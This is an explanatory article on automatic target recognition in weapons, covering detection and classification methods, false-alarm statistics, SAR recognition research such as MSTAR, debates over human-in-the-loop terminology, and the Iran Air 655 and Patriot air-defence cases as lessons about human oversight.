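# Automatic target recognition in weapons and human oversight of its use

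## What target recognition does and where people stand in it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes without a person doing the sorting. The data may come from a thermal camera, a video feed, a laser scanner or a ground-imaging radar. The targets are usually military vehicles, ships or aircraft, but now also include buried bombs and people carrying weapons. Armed forces have worked on ATR since the 1970s. Some missiles use it to find their own targets in the last part of their flight. More often, the software draws a box around an object on a screen and a person decides what to do about it, which engineers call aided target recognition.

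Target recognition software is attractive because it is fast. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, reported that a person using such software could find targets in roughly a tenth of the time a person needed alone. People were still much better than software at telling a target from a bush, but they could not get through everything the sensors collected. This creates a problem for human oversight, because armies adopt the software to make up for people's slowness and then rely on people to check it.

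### Detection, classification, identification

Detection means deciding that something in the image is a target and not clutter, which is what engineers call rocks, bushes and hot patches of ground that resemble a target. Classification puts the object in a broad category, such as tracked or wheeled vehicles in ground combat. Identification names the type, such as a T-72 or an M1 tank. Ratches adds a step between classification and identification, recognition in the narrow sense, which tells a truck from a tank. After identification comes "fingerprinting", which singles out a particular vehicle, such as the car whose occupants planted a roadside bomb.

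These labels mean different things in different settings. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a programme for telling friend from foe among people on foot, in which a person counted as "identified" once the software had determined that they were carrying a large weapon and not a plank or a farm tool. For a camera at the gate of a military base, identification could mean the person's name. A claim that a system "identifies" targets therefore means little without a stated level of identification. Even correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 doesn't establish whose it is, since some NATO armies have used T-72s too. Ratches also pointed out that soldiers in cities increasingly needed to know the intent of a person the sensor had found, which none of these levels covers.

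### One object, from sensor return to attack

When a drone with a thermal camera flies over a tank at the edge of a wood, what its recognition software reports depends partly on choices people made before takeoff. Engineers chose the training images, which determine the vehicles and weather the software can handle. An operator may have told it which types of target to look for that day. Somebody also set its threshold, the score above which it reports an object. Lowering the threshold makes the software detect more tanks but also mistake more rocks for them.

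Software first removes noise from the camera's picture, steadies it and corrects for dead pixels. A quick first stage of detection then marks every region that stands out from its surroundings. A tank's warm engine stands out, but so does a boulder that has been in the sun all afternoon. A second stage measures features of each marked region and compares them with stored models of targets or with patterns from training. If the match scores above a threshold, the software reports the object's position in the image, its latitude and longitude, its class and an estimated probability. No one intervenes before this report, and no one could, because the software processes dozens of frames a second.

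The operator sees the report as a box around a warm blob, and can look for longer, ask for another pass, compare the box with other intelligence, or dismiss it. If the operator accepts it, a commander decides whether to attack, perhaps after asking a legal adviser about the farmhouse behind the wood. Someone then picks a weapon and launches it. While the weapon flies, an operator may still be able to call it off, but only if the radio link works. For the final seconds, software called terminal guidance may take over steering the drone or missile.

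An army can assign many people to these roles or very few. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone involved, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides on the strike. Much of the military case for autonomy is that it could reduce that number.

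### Why most reports can be wrong

Targets are rare, and this does more damage to a recogniser's reports than most people expect.

Suppose a sensor passes over 10,000 objects, of which 50 are targets. The recogniser finds 90% of the targets and wrongly reports 2% of the other objects as targets. It reports 45 real targets (0.90 × 50) and 199 false ones (0.02 × 9,950), so only about 18% of its 244 reports are correct.

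The same recogniser sorted 9,796 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could advertise it as 98% accurate. Yet four out of five reports the operator sees would be wrong. *Definitions and Performance Measures* uses the term "report reliability" for the share of reports that are correct. This share depends heavily on how common targets are. If half of the 10,000 objects were targets, the same software would be right in 4,500 of its 4,600 reports. In the original case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.45% for half the reports to be correct.

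The five targets that the recogniser missed are a separate problem, because they are not on the list and a person who reviews only the list cannot add them.

The 2% figure can't be relied on either, because a measured error rate applies only to the operating conditions of the test: the viewing angle, weather, terrain, sensor settings and state of the target. *Definitions and Performance Measures* treats the rate as a prediction only to the extent that new data resemble the old. A very low rate is also nearly impossible to check. To confirm one false alarm per thousand square kilometres, testers would need to establish what was on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

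False alarms are a problem for soldiers as well as a danger to bystanders. Ratches wrote in 2011 that false alarms in ground combat could be so frequent that operators would switch the software off, and that a crew that fired at a false target gave away its position. Armies therefore have reasons of their own to want a person checking the software's detections, at least while those detections are often wrong.

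### A recogniser, a decision-support system and a weapon

Arguments about "killer robots" often run three different things together.

A recogniser only labels objects. The US Army spent years developing one to find targets for the fire control of the Comanche, a scout helicopter it later cancelled. A decision-support system nominates, ranks or describes targets for people who then decide whether to attack, and it may combine the output of many recognisers with other intelligence. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command used in its 2026 campaign against Iran. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys radar transmitters, has arguably fitted that description since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s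 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, defend the line between decision support and autonomous weapons in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026). They argue that decision support is part of the targeting process and that people stand between its recommendations and any weapon. Bondar and Mande of CSIS want to move the line because they think software that assigns targets and determines when to strike is on its way to selecting and engaging targets as the Pentagon defines it, while the drone only carries out the result. Rules that cover only the drone would then miss the software that makes the choice.

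Horowitz and Kahn describe the existing categories correctly, but their distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons depends on people actually deciding which targets to approve. If those people approve whatever target list they are given, the two differ only in that a person has to click to approve it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe a person's position relative to a "loop", a control engineering term for a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks a target only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the weapon is active.

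The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out the Pentagon's own terms for these weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the "loop" terms. A semi-autonomous weapon, meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, corresponds to a human in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which operators can monitor and halt, corresponds to a human on the loop, and an autonomous weapon without such supervision to a human out of the loop.

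Terms such as "in the loop" match the Pentagon's weapon categories only roughly. The Pentagon counts an operator-supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, because it needs no further input after activation and the supervisor can only stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that an operator chose either the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who chose a formation can therefore be "in the loop" without having approved the individual tank that the weapon hits.

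In an example from the Just Security article, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander chose the formation, but it no longer exists, and the Pentagon's definition does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one at a time.

The same drone can have a person in the loop or on the loop, depending on the procedure its owner sets. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each attack, which puts the person in the loop.

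In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should abandon the concept of the loop altogether. The first objection is that nobody can say where the loop is. For example, a driver who steers and switches on adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Military cases are similarly unclear. A fighter pilot who "calls plays" for an uncrewed wingman might count as in the loop or on it, and a former NATO secretary general has described a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

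DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement. He objects that it leaves out the people who chose the training images and set the threshold, which encourages officials to add a person at the end and consider the matter settled, and that it poorly describes complicated joint work between people and machines. The researcher Heather Roff, in an article from the Future of Life Institute, likewise suspects that talk of keeping a human in the loop is making it harder to think clearly about what is wrong with autonomous systems.

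The most damaging of these problems for oversight is that the terms set no minimum for the operator's involvement. An operator who studies a target for an hour and one who clicks "approve" after two seconds are both in the loop. The terms are still worth keeping to show what happens if the operator does nothing: the attack doesn't happen if the operator is in the loop, but goes ahead if the operator is on the loop. That difference matters when an operator is tired, busy or cut off by jamming, but it doesn't measure control. DiNapoli's preferred replacement, meaningful human control, requires people to keep substantive control over each use of force, but it is also vague until somebody spells out what to look for.

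### What the law asks of the person

The law of war gives some idea of what the person is there to judge. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the three duties that matter most.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian property, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

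A recogniser helps with part of the first duty, distinction. An output of "Tracked vehicle, 87%" is evidence that a target is military, but weak evidence where armies and farmers use the same vehicles. The law also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and the label "soldier" doesn't show whether either is true. The output doesn't address proportionality, which depends on who is in the farmhouse behind the wood and how much the tank matters to today's battle. Meeting the duty to call off an attack requires that someone can still stop it.

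### Three tests for the erosion of oversight

Oversight erodes when a person must still approve the weapon's use but loses some of the time, information or power to refuse that makes approval a real decision. This is harder to spot than an army abolishing the approval step, which is an open change of policy that others can dispute, because the operator is still in place. Detecting erosion requires comparing how long operators have, what they can see and whether they can refuse with the conditions under an earlier system or at an earlier stage of the same one. Oversight may be poor without having eroded, as with a weapon that has allowed operators only two seconds since it entered service.

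Time is the easiest to count. An operator who gives one minute to each of the 244 reports in the example above needs just over four hours. At ten seconds each, the job takes 41 minutes. In air defence, there may be no time for a person to check each target. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns, both in American service since the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. For operator-supervised weapons, the U.S. Department of Defense asks that people be able to halt an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. The time saved by faster recognition could go into checking each target more closely or into handling more targets, and researchers studying oversight have to find out which.

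The operator often sees less than the machine receives. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of a recogniser that takes in 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, while the human views 30 frames a second at 8 bits, with the software's annotations already laid over the picture. Ratches anticipated drones that would narrow the view further by transmitting only the detected targets to save bandwidth. An operator could then check whether the thing in the box looks like a tank, but could not see a school bus just outside it. The Pentagon's rule that operators must get transparent feedback on "system status" does not address this problem, because a weapon can be working properly and still be aimed at the wrong thing.

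Refusal requires a working link and a weapon that will accept the order. Another Just Security article observes that a weapon sent against a fixed target that a person chose in advance still counts as semi-autonomous after jamming has cut its communications. Nobody can recall the weapon at that point. The operator also needs the authority to say no, and some prospect that doing so will not end in a reprimand or a missed quota. Even when these conditions are met, automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, can make refusals rare.

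We can't judge operators by how often they refuse a recogniser's reports unless we also know how reliable the reports are. Operators who approve 98% of reports may be doing their job well if 98% of the reports are right. In the example with 244 reports, the same approval rate would let through at least 194 objects that were not targets.

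## Recognition by threshold and template, 1970s to 2000s

From the 1970s to the 2000s, engineers wrote most of the rules for recognising targets by hand. They set brightness thresholds, chose measurements that separated vehicles from trees, and stored reference images for the software to compare with new ones. The best-documented work used synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A SAR sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite, and a computer combines the echoes collected along its path into an image as sharp as a much longer antenna would give. It works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts its history in 1978 with Seasat-A, the first satellite to carry a SAR.

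In a SAR image, metal corners and plates that send the radar pulse straight back appear as bright dots, while smooth ground that reflects it away appears dark. A tank shows up as a cluster of bright dots with a shadow behind it, and the dots change as the tank turns. Zhou and colleagues list speckle and geometric distortion among the reasons people find these images hard to read. Checking a detection by eye therefore required a trained analyst.

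### Prescreener, discriminator, classifier

Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at MIT, proposed the classic design for SAR recognition in 1993. A prescreener finds bright spots, a discriminator throws out natural clutter such as trees, and a classifier identifies the vehicle.

The software splits the work up to reduce computation. Dudgeon and Lacoss point out in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* that looking for each specific target type everywhere would take a prohibitive amount of processing. The software therefore runs a simple test on the whole image first and saves the more computationally demanding ones for what is left.

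*Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, by Novak, Owirka and Netishen, describes the Lincoln version in detail. The prescreener works on a coarse image with one-metre cells. It groups neighbouring bright cells and cuts out a 120-foot square of the full-resolution image around each group.

The discriminator slides and rotates a tank-sized rectangle over the square until the rectangle holds as much radar energy as possible, which gives the object's position and orientation. It then takes three measurements of texture. One of them, an approximate fractal dimension, helps to separate natural objects from man-made ones. It counts how many boxes of two by two pixels it takes to cover the 50 brightest pixels, then takes the base-2 logarithm of 50 divided by that count. A tree needed 41 boxes because its bright pixels were scattered, which gives a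 value of 0.29. The roof of a house needed only 21 because its bright pixels formed lines and patches, which gives 1.25.

*Discriminating Targets from Clutter* (Kreithen, 1993) explains that even a perfect discriminator would pass every man-made object. Buildings and bridges would get through, and a tractor might. Only the classifier can reject these objects. It compares each one with stored images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, and labels it clutter if no match scores at least 0.7.

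Novak and colleagues tried the system on five square kilometres of clutter and 339 images of targets, about half of them under radar camouflage.

| After this stage | False alarms per km² | Uncamouflaged targets kept | Camouflaged targets kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | 30 | 100% | 82% |
| Discriminator | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Classifier | 0.3 | 100% | 70% |

The perfect scores mean very little, because the team trained the system on those same uncamouflaged targets and set its thresholds to keep all of them. The camouflaged targets are the real test. The system lost 30% of them and named the right type for 85% of those it kept, so it found and correctly named about 60%. The final false-alarm figure is also uncertain, since 0.3 per square kilometre over five square kilometres is only one or two false alarms.

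These results depended on the radar as well as the software. The images combined three polarisations, or orientations of the radar wave. With a single polarisation and the same number of false alarms, the system kept 24% of the camouflaged targets.

### The constant-false-alarm-rate detector

A fixed brightness threshold is unsuitable for the prescreener because a wood returns more power than a meadow. If engineers set the threshold on a meadow, the software will report half the wood as possible targets. The constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector avoids this by calculating a new threshold for each cell from the cells around it.

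In its simplest form, the detector multiplies the mean power of N neighbouring cells by a constant α to set a threshold, and reports a detection if the power in the cell under test is higher. It leaves the cells immediately beside that cell out of the mean, so that a large target doesn't raise its own threshold. The engineer has to find the α that gives a chosen false-alarm probability P.

Suppose that clutter power follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, a standard model for radar speckle. The chance that a clutter cell exceeds some level t is then e^(−t/μ). If the detector had the exact value of μ, the right threshold would be μ × ln(1/P), which for P = one in a million is 13.8 times the mean. But it has only an estimate, Z, from N cells. When Z happens to come out low, ordinary clutter gets through. The overall false-alarm probability is an average over all the values Z could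 take:

P = E[e^(−αZ/μ)]

Z is the sum of N independent powers divided by N, so this average splits into N identical factors. For exponential clutter, each factor equals 1/(1 + α/N). That gives

P = (1 + α/N)^(−N), and so α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1).

With N = 16 and P = one in a million, α is about 21.9. It drops to 15.1 with 80 neighbours and approaches 13.8 as N grows, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of the mean. At a resolution of one metre, a square kilometre has a million cells, so this value of P would produce about one false alarm per square kilometre.

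The formula no longer contains the mean μ, so the false-alarm rate is the same over the meadow and the wood, and nobody has to measure how bright either is. This holds only if the neighbouring cells resemble the cell under test, which they often don't.

A cell just inside the edge of the wood might have eight of its 16 neighbours in the wood and eight in a meadow that returns a tenth of the power. The meadow cells lower the threshold, and the same calculation now gives a false-alarm probability of about one in 2,800, roughly 360 times the intended rate. This increase occurs along treelines, where armies often hide tanks.

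Neighbours can also push the threshold too high. If two tanks, each 100 times as bright as the ground, are close enough to be among each other's 16 neighbours, the mean rises to about seven times the ground level. The threshold rises to about 158 times the ground level, so the detector misses both tanks. Weatherwax (2005) writes in *An Improved Method for Detection of Stationary Targets* that the Lincoln detector works very well when targets are reasonably far apart or the clutter is not too severe.

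The Lincoln detector, a slightly different one, subtracted the mean brightness of 80 surrounding cells from that of the test cell, divided the result by their standard deviation, and reported the cell if the quotient exceeded a fixed threshold. This gives a constant false-alarm rate if the clutter follows a bell curve. Novak and colleagues acknowledged that high-resolution clutter usually doesn't, so the detector's false-alarm rate varied, but they still found it effective.

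*Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in pattern-recognition terms, CFAR amounts to a one-class classifier whose class is clutter. The detector models the statistics of the background but not of targets, so a bus in a field can trigger it as easily as a tank can.

### Matching against templates and models

A template is a stored image of one vehicle type seen from one direction. The Lincoln team made 72 templates for each vehicle, one for every five degrees of rotation. Each was the average of several radar images taken close together. The classifier compares the image of an unknown object with all the templates and picks the vehicle type whose template matches best. A later version scored each match by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

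Templates work if the target looks as it did when engineers collected the images. But a vehicle's radar image also changes with the radar's vertical viewing angle, the position of the turret and anything the crew has strapped to the hull. Covering ten vertical angles and eight turret positions would take 5,760 templates per vehicle instead of 72. Novak and colleagues expected a full set to be unwieldy.

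Model-based matching replaces this library with predictions. The software first forms a few guesses, such as "a T-72 facing north-east with its turret turned left". It uses a model of the vehicle to predict the features each guess should produce in the radar image, then checks them against the actual image. Dudgeon and Lacoss stress that these features are identifiable parts of the target, such as the gun or turret, and the relations between them. In principle, the software could then still recognise a tank with its rear half hidden behind a barn, whereas a single score for the whole image would fall. However, somebody has to build an accurate model of every vehicle, and in 1993 analysts were still building some of these by hand.

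### MSTAR

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, sponsored the biggest attempt at the model-based approach, the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) argued in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a predictive model could adjust to new situations without retraining, while software that relied on measured examples was limited to the situations in its database. The programme set out to test this under "extended operating conditions", which included other viewing angles, turned turrets, different equipment, partly hidden vehicles and variants of the same type.

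MSTAR's most lasting product was a database of measured radar images. In the autumn of 1995, an airborne radar imaged vehicles from every side at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Researchers have used the public release ever since, and later used it to test neural networks. The usual ten classes are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 troop carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer.

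In the standard test, the software trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle), and then has to recognise vehicles at 15°. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, compared published methods and found that they averaged 99.1% accuracy on the easiest ten-class version. That version uses the same individual T-72 for training and testing, so the software only has to recognise a tank it has already seen, from an angle two degrees lower. When the training and test sets both included three T-72s and three BMP-2s, the average was 96.5%.

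Even these figures may overstate how well the software performs. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf warn that the backgrounds in the training and test images are so alike that a method can score well even with the target absent from the scene. Developers also had the test images and could tune their methods to them.

### Accuracy after a change of angle, vehicle or resolution

The most common extended test changes the depression angle. After training on three vehicles at 17°, the methods in Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's comparison averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30° but only 76.32% at 45°. At 45°, the best method reached 91.72% and the worst 36.32%, barely better than guessing among three vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) likewise found that accuracy depended largely on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle.

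The viewing angle can easily change that much in flight. From an aircraft at 5,000 metres, the line of sight to a tank slopes down at 17° when the horizontal distance is about 16 kilometres, and at 45° when it is 5 kilometres. Flying closer would help a human observer but could make this software perform worse.

Changes to the vehicle had a smaller but noticeable effect. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, built templates from ten MSTAR vehicles and tested them on eight others. One test T-72 carried fuel drums on its rear, unlike the T-72 in the templates, and the classifier rejected 39 of its 255 images as unknown. It rejected only four of 251 images of a T-72 without side skirts. Worrell, Parker and Bryant also found that variants of some vehicle types differed significantly in their radar images. Crews can therefore degrade such a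 classifier's performance unintentionally when they load their tanks for a long drive.

Vehicles missing from the library caused more dangerous errors. Novak and colleagues included two American vehicles without templates, a Humvee and an M35 truck, and the correct answer for both was "unknown". At a resolution of 30 centimetres, the classifier misidentified 57 of 244 Humvee images as vehicles in its library. At half a metre it misidentified 183, and at one metre 222. It most often labelled the Humvee an M113, an American troop carrier, but at one metre it labelled it a Soviet-designed armoured vehicle 59 times.

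The overall share of correct answers fell from 93.9% at 30-centimetre resolution to 84.1% at half a metre and 45.4% at one metre. Software that sharpened the one-metre images raised the last figure to 73.4%. The Pentagon planned to search large areas at one-metre resolution. The Humvee result is a concern for civilian safety because military libraries leave out almost every vehicle that civilians drive.

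### The analysts beside the software

Novak and colleagues developed their classifier for Semi-Automated IMINT Processing (SAIP), a DARPA project ("IMINT" is short for "image intelligence"). *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) describes an aided target recognition system that combined recognition algorithms with human image analysts.

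Before SAIP, seven analysts and a supervisor typically took about thirty minutes to produce a target report. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor were to produce one within five minutes of receiving the data, which would cut the labor from 240 person-minutes to 15.

SAIP gave the analysts more information, although the cut in their time, taken alone, looks like a severe erosion of oversight. It showed them a sharpened image of each candidate, the best-matching templates and a confidence value for each type. They could order a closer radar look at 30-centimetre resolution, and they made the final decision on the target's type before the report went to a commander. Much of the time saved had previously been spent searching empty ground. The published accuracy figures cover only the software, so they don't show whether three people could judge the candidates as well as eight had.

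The amount of imagery could have overwhelmed the analysts. The new Global Hawk drone was to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day. In the team's full test of the software, on 30 square kilometres of clutter, the three stages together kept about 80% of targets and let through three false alarms, or 0.1 per square kilometre. At that rate, a day's flying would yield 14,000 false alarms, nearly ten a minute. SAIP had further filters that the test left out, including one that detected changes since an earlier image, so the real number could have been lower, but about a fifth of the targets would still not have reached the analysts' list.

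### Weapons that found their own targets

While analysts were checking the software's results on radar images, some weapons were already attacking targets identified by their own recognisers. They mostly avoided the problem of finding a tank in a landscape by seeking targets that emitted signals or had little around them that the recogniser could confuse with a target.

The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979, was a torpedo inside a capsule moored in deep water. It listened for passing vessels, ignored surface ships, and released the torpedo when it detected a submarine. The torpedo then homed in with its own sonar. People decided where and when to lay the mine but did not approve individual attacks. The mine did not distinguish submarines by nationality, so planners also had to keep friendly ones out of the area.

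Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area, compares the radio signals it receives with stored descriptions of enemy radars, and dives into a transmitter that matches. Before launch, the crew sets the search area and the kinds of radar to attack. This is a much easier recognition problem than MSTAR's, because an active radar broadcasts a signature that objects such as rocks don't have. But the signal contains no information about who is near the antenna, so any judgment about civilians has to be made before launch and cover everywhere the drone might find a radar.

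Britain's Brimstone missile, in service from 2005, was built for the harder task of finding armoured vehicles on land. Its short-wavelength radar scanned the ground ahead, and its software compared the returns with stored characteristics of armoured vehicles to tell them from cars and buildings. An aircrew could fire it at a column they could not see. They set the area in which it could search for targets, so that it would ignore friendly troops on the way, and it would destroy itself if it found no suitable target.

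Brimstone was usable in large part because a person limited its search area, since a recogniser is right more often where targets are common. Targets make up most of the objects in a box drawn around an armoured column in open country, but only a minority in a box of the same size over a town. The person's judgment about where to draw the box could therefore matter more than the quality of the recogniser.

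In all three weapons, a person chose a place and a kind of target, and the machine chose the particular object. The designers had never included a step for a person to approve each target, but oversight could increase after a weapon entered service. In Afghanistan, British forces needed a person to pick out the target, often with civilians or friendly troops nearby. From 2008 they had a version of Brimstone with a second, laser-guided mode, which let the crew or a soldier on the ground mark the vehicle the missile should hit.

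## Operators of automated air defences, 1988 to 2005

Air defence crews were among the first people to supervise automated weapons in combat, and official inquiries recorded what they saw and did in three mistaken shootdowns. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews trusted wrong classifications and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

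These systems recognise aircraft from radar tracks instead of images. A track gives an object's position, height, speed and course. The system also sends a radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or may have a broken transponder.

### Iran Air 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers can track many aircraft at once. Aegis didn't identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to. The crew also decided whether to fire, and the captain had to turn a key to do so, which meant there was a human in the loop.

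The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared data tapes from the USS Vincennes, which shot down the airliner, with the crew's testimony. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Times below are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

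| Time | Distance | Altitude on the tapes | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
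| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports of falling altitude begin shortly afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The ship launches two missiles |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily until the missile hit it. It also recorded only one transponder code from the aircraft, a type used by both civilian and military aircraft. The military code probably came from another aircraft. The identification operator had aimed the IFF equipment at the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

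A second crew member, the tactical information coordinator, repeated the query and got only the ordinary code. This should have counted against the F-14 label, but the label remained on the large screens in front of the captain.

Those screens couldn't show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on a small read-out at each console, where the coordinator should have seen it rising. Instead the coordinator called out that the aircraft was descending, and was yelling by the end. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the read-out on the console directly in front. The officer later testified that data "to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was watching the gunboats and didn't normally use the read-out, because the operators were better trained to read it.

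It is still uncertain why the coordinator saw a descent. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what they expect. The inquiry also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out the distance, which was falling, instead of the altitude. Another possible source of error appears in the tapes. Early in the flight the aircraft's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and at 06:52 an operator briefly called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up on the data link between the ships, but an operator who typed an old number could still read accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

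The crew's memories were also unreliable. Several remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell to the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. In the first public account, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the mistake by describing the plane as diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

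### What the crew could have done

The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. That was enough time for several checks, most of them quick. The adviser could have looked at the read-out, and the identification operator could have moved the IFF equipment to follow the aircraft. An officer did suggest that it was a commercial flight, but the captain only raised a hand in acknowledgement. The crew also had a flight timetable, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

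The crew also took the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility, although their radio warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they meant. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, sent a warning that included the aircraft's transponder code, which the pilot could have recognised. The captain of the Sides had judged the aircraft harmless, and some of his crew thought it was a pilgrimage flight. The Sides, which had no Aegis system, was under the tactical control of the Vincennes by then, but these doubts did not reach the captain of the Vincennes before he fired.

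The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether correct altitude reports would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely, because the aircraft was still approaching in silence and might have been an attacker. General George Crist of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. Crist and Fogarty's view is more convincing, because the captain had already declined to fire at 20 miles, and the reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

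Crowe was right, though, that the aircraft would have been a suspect even without the F-14 label. A less redacted copy of the US Department of Defense report shows that standing guidance required ships to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist ordered a correction. Aegis recorded the airliner's height and code correctly, but the label on its track came from a rule people had written before the flight.

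*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the accident further back, to the way the Navy bought its software. In the usual "waterfall" process, contractors fix the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence, so operators cannot comment until changes are already expensive. It argues that this process set the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries up to fail. The large screens are good evidence for that view, since Crowe praised Aegis for working as designed but still recommended that the Navy look at adding altitude to the display.

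### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode

Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, classifies what it tracks. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which a human in the loop must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which a human on the loop can only stop an engagement.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything coming in would be an enemy warhead. Patriot had to work lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Early studies found its software too "brittle" for that, meaning that it handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

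Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. The Army was pleased with the system and kept using automatic mode after the war. Hawley warned against this in 1992, without effect.

The 1991 war had also exposed a fault that operators couldn't catch. A timing error in Patriot's software grew the longer the computer ran, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. A Scud got through and killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* reports that specialists already had a fix but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

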